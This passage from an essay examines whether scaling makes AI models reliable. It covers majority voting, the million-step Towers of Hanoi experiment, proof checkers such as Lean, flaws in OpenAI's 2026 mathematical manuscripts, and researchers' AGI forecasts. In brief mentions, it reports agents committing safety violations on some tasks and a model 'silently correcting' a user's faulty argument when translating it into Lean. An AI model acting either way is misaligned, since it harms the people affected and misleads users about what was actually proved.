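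Verifiability alone can't explain the pattern, because it is easy to check whether a model has read a clock correctly or told somebody to drive to a car wash. Karpathy therefore adds that developers have to care about the task. They build training exercises for work that customers will pay for, which leaves out many checkable tasks. He also gives an example from pretraining. GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy believes this was mainly because OpenAI had added a great deal of chess data, though many people took it for general progress. He cites only something he read online. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which he had an AI model write and then checked, also attributes the pattern to how well the training data cover a task and how much the task is worth.

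On this view, a field should improve quickly once developers build training exercises for it, while similar fields without exercises lag behind. Weaknesses that nobody pays to fix should persist across model generations. More training on the same mix of tasks should make models better at what they already do well without fixing their weak areas.

Several results fit these predictions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on the car-wash question. Users report that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what people want. Mollick found that Claude Fable 5.2's remaining faults were in taste and judgement, which no simple program can grade. In Princeton's study, accuracy rose steadily but the ability to tell successes from failures did not, as one would expect if training rewarded only success.

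But the explanation is hard to test from outside. If a model is bad at something checkable, one can always say its developer didn't care enough, and companies rarely publish what they trained a model on. A fair test would train copies of one model on different sets of exercises and measure them all on tasks none had been trained on.

How much the gaps matter depends on whether training in one field improves performance in others. In a December 2025 passage that Willison (2025) also quotes, Karpathy writes that models trained on automatically checked puzzles learn to break problems into steps and to go back when an approach fails. Those habits are useful well beyond puzzles. DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters may be an example of such transfer, but Kalai and colleagues had to assume that its training data resembled V3's, and it may have practised similar questions. In Sinha and colleagues'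 experiment, the reasoning models also kept adding correctly after the researchers had filled the record with wrong answers.

Reasoning helps much less when a model must notice an unstated condition. Kimi K2 Thinking usually failed the car-wash question, and DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro did worse than R1 on Wu and colleagues' impossible requests. The models differ in other ways too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they suggest that working step by step carries over to new problems more readily than knowing which facts matter.

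Karpathy expects developers to eventually extend automatic rewards to almost everything, and he suggests using a panel of language models to judge writing. More reinforcement learning could then fill many of the gaps, but the result would depend on how good the judges are. For example, a model trained on the faulty grades from Li and colleagues' grading model would have learned to make the same mistake every time.

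## Building dependable systems from fallible models

Engineers often build dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail. For example, computer memory occasionally flips a bit, and error-correcting codes restore it, so programmers can treat the memory as perfect. Developers can do something similar with language models by comparing several attempts at a task or checking each attempt with other software.

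### Majority voting

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Xuezhi Wang, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for models that write out their reasoning. The researchers let the model pick tokens at random so that its reasoning varied between attempts, then counted only the final answers. Scores rose for all four models they tested. With 40 attempts per problem, Google's PaLM went from 56.5% to 74.4% on the GSM8K word problems, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

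Voting across several attempts makes a model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether that answer is right or wrong. If five independent attempts are each right 90% of the time, at least three will be right 99.1% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, at least three will be right just 32% of the time.

The 32% is calculated as if the wrong answers all agree. If they differ, the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes. If a model gives the right sum 30% of the time and each of ten wrong sums 7% of the time, a vote over enough attempts will nearly always pick the right one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) offers the intuition that voting works because several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while faulty ones tend to go wrong in different ways. But if the model gives one wrong sum 40% of the time and the right sum 30%, more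 attempts make that wrong sum more certain to win.

Voting therefore can't correct errors that the attempts share. A model that always fails the same tenth of the questions stays at 90% however many attempts are counted. PaLM still missed a quarter of the GSM8K problems when it voted over 40 attempts, because on those problems a wrong answer was at least as common as the right one. Voting also wouldn't have helped the many models that failed Opper's car-wash question in every repeat.

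Asking several different models may help, but they learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. In Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, a mathematics professor reports that every model they asked made the same subtle error on an advanced topic, though this is one person's experience. All four models also failed on some of Mehta's bugs in every run, but faulty tests may be part of the reason.

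Voting also requires answers that software can match. Two runs that both answer 737 clearly agree, but two essays never match word for word.

### A million steps without an error

Voting on complete answers doesn't help with a very long task, because errors compound and no attempt may be entirely right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) voted on every step instead. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks in this experiment. Leading reasoning models of the time usually succeeded only up to five or six disks when they wrote out all the moves themselves.

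The researchers' system handled each move as follows:

1. A program gave the model the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. The model returned one move and the resulting position.
2. The program threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collected more answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Two answers counted as the same only if they matched exactly.
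4. It passed the winning position to a fresh copy of the model, which saw none of the earlier reasoning.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small one that doesn't reason at length before it answers. The system made every move correctly.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The right answer is then the first to get k votes ahead with probability

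1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move. A better model needs fewer votes, but it doesn't have to be perfect. If p is below 50% in this worst case, no lead is large enough.

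The formula assumes that every move is equally hard, which was nearly true. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both. In the full run, however, one move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and made an illegal move. These answers recorded the resulting position in different ways, so their votes weren't counted together, and the right answer eventually won. If the model had misread the position more often and always in the same way, the illegal move would have won the vote.

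Throwing away suspicious answers made such shared errors rarer. About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied most of the solution. They told the model to start by moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then alternate between making the only legal move with another disk and moving the smallest disk clockwise again. This procedure determines every move, and a short ordinary program could follow it, as they acknowledge. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than find one. In a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, GPT-4.1 mini also had to decide how to split up the work. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

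The puzzle result is strong evidence that a fallible model can carry out a very long procedure without error, but much real work has no single right next step. Two runs may write different but equally good replies to a customer, and the first serious mistake may be in how the model divides up the job. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems people or models can split into steps this small.

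### What a checker can add

A checker can pick out a right answer even if the model usually gives a wrong one. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right, if the model is right 30% of the time | The same, if the model is right 1% of the time |
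|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 5% | 90% | 17% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Retrying until an answer passes makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but doesn't change these figures. On hard tasks, where right answers are rare, most answers that pass are wrong, even if the checker catches 95% of errors.

Tests for code usually belong in the middle rows. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it covers only cases that somebody thought of. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but is wrong about 2100.

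A proof checker such as Lean comes close to the last row. The user writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as formal steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a model may misjudge whether a formal statement matches the intended one, but it can't turn an unproved result into a proved one.

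### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by a model it had not released. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group answers one problem, the model produced publishable results for about 9% of the problems. Readers need a way to tell which of those results are correct.

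Lean provides a formal check for some results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* put the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42% in October. For the rest, readers depend on experts. The day after OpenAI released the papers, it withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated one argument and two papers built on it, and it revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said its own audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

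Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only one that Lean had verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the verified results first. In August the company had published just ten results and had the model write a Lean proof of each, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

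### When the formal statement says something else

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. The faithful version requires the set to be non-empty and states that there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y. Two small changes have very different effects:

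- If the model forgets to require a non-empty set, the statement becomes false, because an empty set has no points at all. No valid proof exists, so Lean exposes the mistake.
- If the model swaps the order and writes that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement is true of any function, since x can be y itself. Lean will accept a proof, but the proof shows nothing about maxima.

Mistakes that weaken a theorem are therefore more dangerous than mistakes that make it false, and they are also common. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. One system produced valid Lean code for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% of its translations passed a check of their meaning, so about a third of the valid ones failed. Somebody still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, although this is usually far less work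 than reading the proof.

Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, but the user's argument is still wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for a translation that turns a false claim into a true one.

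Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five, so the code doesn't support the paper's stronger claim. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean confirms the main theorem and take no position on whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians can then rely on the theorem, but they can't assume that the paper's intermediate results are true.

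### Models as their own checkers

A model can also check its own answers. This takes few extra resources and works on ordinary prose, but the model may repeat the misreading that caused the error. Today Headline reports that AI systems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad often wrote several solutions, graded them and submitted the best. The olympiad's president said he couldn't validate the companies' methods, so it's unclear from their gold-medal scores how much self-grading contributed. In a 2025 experiment by Sinha and colleagues, telling models to check their own answers helped less than removing earlier turns from the record.

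In 2026 Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to look for mismatches between the lemma and its Lean version. It found the extra derivative in under four minutes, and the researchers also traced it in the code themselves. A model can find a real flaw in another model's difficult work, but the researchers had told Astra where to look.

Models can also reject good work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the October results. Sol called it "a serious hallucination", but the article doesn't establish that the result is wrong. Such a verdict needs checking, as with Li and colleagues' faulty grading model.

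A model's stated confidence would be a poor check on its answers, judging by the most accurate agent in Princeton's data. Asking the model about the relevant fact in a new question, without the original story, may work better. When Wu and colleagues retested models this way after they had gone along with impossible requests, the models usually produced the fact. But this check requires someone or something to know which fact to ask about.

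### Whether this counts as scaling

Votes, tests and proof checkers all come from outside the model, so they don't count as scaling alone if that means a larger pretrained model that answers directly. Scale still makes them more effective, because a more accurate model needs fewer votes and produces more answers that pass a check. In the Towers of Hanoi calculation, raising the accuracy of each vote from 60% to 90% cuts the average number of votes per move from 210 to 10.

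If scaling also includes reinforcement learning and inference-time computation, majority voting counts as scaling because it only runs the same model more often. A model's review of its own work also counts. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's olympiad team relied on general methods like these rather than special mathematical tools. The million-step result only partly counts, because people wrote the procedure and divided up the task. Using Lean as a separate check on finished answers doesn't count as scaling, though developers can also use it during training to decide which proofs to reward.

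If scaling includes scaling the whole system, all of these methods count as scaling, and a model that makes mistakes can already produce dependable answers. But much of that dependability comes from the kernel, a small program that doesn't improve when developers train a larger model. Scaling has contributed models that can write proofs for the kernel to check. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), says companies are interested in mathematics because they hope to combine machine learning's insights with mathematical precision.

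On any of these readings, some tasks have no easy check. Research mathematics is one of them until someone writes the proof in formal code. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI accepts that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

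Long-range forecasts and career advice are hard to check in time to be useful. People may disagree about what makes a poem or a website good. It is also hard to check whether a model has understood what a user wants, since only the user knows, and the request may be too vague to show it. A wrong refund is easy to recognise once the customer complains, but by then the money has gone, so the company needs a check before the agent pays.

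## Researchers' views on whether scaling is enough

When nobody can check the work in time, a dependable system needs a model that rarely makes mistakes. Researchers disagree about how to build one, though they agree on some points. In 2025 The Decoder wrote that Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, broadly agreed that scaling up the language models of the time would not be enough for AGI. The dispute is mostly about whether scaling in a broader sense, which also includes reinforcement learning, inference-time computation and the surrounding software, would be enough. Most forecasts are about AGI, so readers often have to infer what they imply about consistency.

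### More of the same methods

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, thinks AI's tasks have changed far more than the methods behind it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, he said that Google still relies on deep learning, pretraining, reinforcement learning and optimization techniques whose principles are similar to those of the past, but that models now have to infer what people want, deal with ambiguity and work alongside them.

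This is scaling in a wide sense. Kavukcuoglu also mentioned architectural improvements, and said that many of the ideas in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 were at least a year old. He made no prediction about elementary errors, but if the same methods can teach models to infer intent, errors like the one about the car wash should become rarer.

Human-in-Loop-Bench comes close to testing whether scaling is enough. It gives agents coding and database tasks with some necessary information missing, and the agent has to notice the gap and ask for what it needs. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay on why AI has had so little effect on the economy, reports that models with complete information solved about 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. With information missing, they solved 4–24%, and GPT-5.5 later raised the best score to about 29%. If models trained by the same methods stay near that level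 for several generations, that would be evidence against relying on those methods alone.

In November 2026 Kavukcuoglu also credited recent rapid progress to models that help develop their successors (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Such models could help with rare errors by doing much of the searching for them, but a model may overlook errors that it shares with its successor.

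Kavukcuoglu has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that investors are worried about the return.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AGI sooner than most. At Davos in January 2025 he forecast AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest, according to a second-hand account in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). A system could fit that description and still make elementary errors, such as misreading clocks, if it beat people at almost everything else. The wording also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed when it repeats a task. Anthropic sells access to its models, so Amodei gains if customers and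 investors believe the forecast.

### Scaling with one or two breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, is sure that large models will be part of AGI, but not whether they will be "a key component or the only component". In an interview at Davos in January 2026 (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*), he said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He accepted that scaling existing ideas might be enough, but said that, if pushed, he would lean the other way.

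Hassabis had given the same number eight months earlier, saying that AGI might need "one or two more new breakthroughs" and that developers need both scale and new ideas (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). In the same conversation, Google co-founder Sergey Brin guessed that better algorithms would matter more than extra computation, as he said they had in other fields, such as simulating the attraction between many bodies.

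Hassabis has repeatedly said that consistency is one of the things current AI lacks. In January 2025 he said that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board" (Kantrowitz 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). He named consistency again in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, and added that scaling still brought gains, though "a bit less" than at the start.

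It isn't obvious how the breakthroughs Hassabis describes would make a model consistent. One is continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its release. Today's models are "kind of frozen", as he put it in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). If a user corrects a frozen model, the correction lasts only while it remains in the text the model can see, so the model may repeat the mistake in the next conversation. A model that kept learning could correct itself permanently, but it could also learn new mistakes. Its answers to the same question would also change over time, which might make it less consistent from run to run.

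The link with memory is clearer. Arachne cites LOCA-Bench, which tests agents in office settings as the amount of material grows. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model when the test appeared in February 2026, succeeded 96% of the time with 8,000 tokens but only 14.7% of the time with 256,000. A model that kept track of the important points could avoid some of those failures.

Hassabis's view is hard to test because he uses "scaling" broadly. He told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation", and he is open to systems that combine a neural network with other methods, as AlphaGo did with a search program, so almost any success could count as either scaling or a breakthrough. It would be fairly clear evidence against him if a frozen model became consistent through more training of the current kind. He would also be wrong about what is missing if models learned continually and planned well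 but still failed at elementary mathematics. His view also suits Google, whose large research staff he described as an advantage in pursuing both scale and new ideas.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started his own AI company, gave a different reason for doubt in November 2025. He said that models generalise much worse than people, meaning they cope less well with cases unlike those they trained on. If he is right, developers can fix the failures they know about, but slightly different questions will expose new ones, as happened when KataGo's developer trained it against the ring attack. It would be evidence against his view if a model trained on one set of everyday questions did as well as people on quite different ones.

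### How Hassabis's timeline has moved

Hassabis's definition of AGI requires consistency, so his forecasts for AGI are also forecasts about consistency. In October 2026 he said he expected AGI within two to three years. If he is right, elementary errors should be nearly gone by 2028 or 2029.

Several reports give Demis Hassabis's earlier estimates. *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* (Sharma) covers the New Delhi summit, and an automatic transcript of Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis* includes the figure he gave in April. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a talk at Stanford around the start of June.

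| Date | Estimate | AGI would arrive | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| February 2026 | five to eight years | 2031–2034 | Sharma |
| April 2026 | "like 2030" | about 2030 | Y Combinator |
| About June 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
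| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 | Mint |

The October forecast falls within the range he gave in January 2025, though it looks like a sharp change from the start of 2026. His estimates moved later, then earlier again. Mint reports that earlier in 2026 he put AGI three to five years away, which doesn't match what he said in January or February. Free Press Journal notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

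In April, Hassabis described his view as steady. He told a podcast that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and that "we're pretty much on track". But three months earlier, the earliest date in Hassabis's own range for AGI had been 2031.

Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents. It also reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. The dates he predicts publicly may therefore reflect what he wants people to do as well as what he expects. They are weak evidence that anyone has found a way to make models consistent.

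### A different design

LeCun's objection applies to any system that still relies on a language model to produce answers one token at a time. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagrees with people like LeCun who see large models as a dead end.

Of these researchers, LeCun gives the most specific reason to expect unreliable answers, which is that small errors add up with every token. A model that dependably completed long tasks without any outside check would be evidence against his argument. GPT-5 came some way towards this in 2025 with very long sums, although most work is much harder than adding numbers. LeCun also has a commercial stake in the answer, because he has left Meta and founded a company that is developing an alternative to language models.

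Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, wrote in June 2026 that AGI won't arrive this decade and that current systems aren't close. He gave the same reasons Hassabis had given at Davos, that AI can't yet invent a theory like general relativity, create a new genre of art or match an athlete's control of the body. None of these reasons concerns elementary errors, so models could stop making such errors by 2028 without reaching AGI this decade, or a brilliant system could reach it while still making them.

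Marcus's criticism of reliability is separate and easier to test. If he is right that systematic failures come with the present design, the best models should keep failing on new elementary questions more often than people do. The best models have roughly matched people on Li and colleagues' paired everyday questions, but they often failed Wu and colleagues' deliberately harder ones. Marcus isn't a neutral judge either, since he publishes his criticism in a newsletter that asks readers to subscribe in support.

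### Reliability as a separate goal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the study of 15 models, argue that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy and work on it directly. They don't claim that language models can never become dependable. They draw on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate gives too little information about the accidents that matter. In their tests, according to Arachne, GPT-5.5 committed safety violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. An airline using such an agent would need to know its violation rate even if it handled most bookings correctly.

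If reliability is a separate goal from accuracy, it could lag as accuracy improves. The slow rise in the Princeton study's overall reliability score supports this, but the most accurate agents in the study were also the most consistent. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be weaker if every part of reliability, including the ability to recognise failures, began to rise in step with accuracy without special effort. They also have a public position to defend, since they wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

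Arachne applies the same distinction to forecasts. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test scores into one number, and people often use it to judge how fast AI is improving. It takes each model's highest score on each test, and none of those tests reports pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts. A rising index therefore doesn't show that models are becoming more consistent. The essay proposes a second index for reliability.

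However, the essay's evidence mixes unreliability with lack of ability. On a test of customer support for a bank, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 37% of single attempts and solved about 21% of the tasks in all four attempts. If it had a 37% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 2% of them in all four attempts (0.37^4 ≈ 0.02). It therefore solved some tasks fairly dependably and consistently failed many others, so making its results more repeatable wouldn't help much.

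On a test of tax work, by contrast, GPT-5.5 Pro answered about 78% of the questions correctly on average, and about 29% correctly in all five attempts. Since 0.78^5 is also about 0.29, 29% is about the lowest five-out-of-five score possible with that average. Either every question was equally hard for the model, which would be unusual, or somebody calculated the second figure from the first instead of measuring it.

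SusVibes, which tests whether agents write secure code, illustrates why one score isn't enough. Claude Fable 5, working in the coding tool Cursor, produced code that worked 72.6% of the time, but only 29% met the test's standard for security. A company that checked only whether the code worked would miss the security problems.

Arachne expects AI to remain unreliable well into the future, while admitting that nobody can show this with any real confidence. Its argument starts from the finding that accuracy on a test usually follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows tenfold, then tenfold again. A standard curve of this kind is

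accuracy = 1 / (1 + k × C^(−a))

where C is computation and k and a are constants. Once accuracy is high, the error rate is close to k × C^(−a), the same power law that makes each extra nine expensive.

The essay estimates that effective computation, which accounts for more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year since 2022, or 10,000-fold in four years. Another 10,000-fold increase would cut errors 100-fold if a, the exponent relating errors to computation, were 0.5, but only tenfold if it were 0.25. According to the essay, such growth probably can't continue because of the cost and electricity it requires. This is a good reason not to assume that more computation alone will eliminate errors. But nobody knows the right exponent for elementary errors, and developers have cheaper ways to remove the failures they know about.

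### What surveys have asked

In the best-known survey of researchers on scaling, a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. About three-quarters of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question was whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, so the answers don't show whether researchers expect scaling to make models consistent. A researcher who expects scaling to remove elementary errors but not to produce scientific creativity would answer "unlikely", and so would one who expects the errors to remain and thinks that AGI has to be free of them. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also unclear, since it could mean larger pretraining alone or everything companies were doing in 2025, including reinforcement learning. Hassabis could have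 answered "likely" or "unlikely", depending on whether he counted continual learning as a current approach.

In December 2025 Anthropic surveyed 81,000 people around the world, with Claude's help. According to Arachne, the worry they mentioned most often was unreliability, which covered hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the effort of checking results. The survey shows that errors mattered to people who used AI, but not whether researchers expected errors to continue.

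Companies' behaviour offers indirect evidence for the same view. In a February 2026 study by Pan and colleagues, which Arachne cites, 68% of agents in use at real organisations took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Businesses may limit agents this way because the agents fail, but they may also do it because the law requires it or because the technology is new.

### Earlier predictions and what happened

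In 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It has done badly as a forecast about capability, since AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. His warning that the systems would remain unreliable has held up better. Models released in 2026 still failed many of the elementary tests, although evidence on the newest models is limited.

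LeCun's 2023 argument also has a mixed record. The time horizons METR measures have grown many times over since then, but this doesn't refute him, because he allowed for falling error rates. Even Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was far shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%, so agents still fail at long tasks too often to work unsupervised.

In December 2024 Oriol Vinyals, a technical leader of Gemini at Google DeepMind, said that larger models alone were no longer enough. He compared the effort to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make a huge difference but ten more minutes after seven hours make none. He also expected superhuman results to come first in scientific fields with clear measures of success, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift*. Mathematics in 2026 fits that prediction well, because a program can check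 a formal proof.

Hassabis said in January 2026 that Google had never doubted progress would continue, because developers could still get more out of pretraining, later training and longer reasoning. His view and Vinyals's remark about larger models can both be right if much of the improvement came from later training and longer reasoning. Some people wrongly took slower gains from model size as a sign that AI had stalled.

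Optimists have also been wrong about timing. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September, which didn't happen on time. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. A 2026 study of 100,000 developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff, which Arachne cites, found that coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%, with no appreciable effect on how much people used the apps. Unreliable code may partly explain the gap, but the researchers measured output, not errors, and a new product also needs design, approval and customers.
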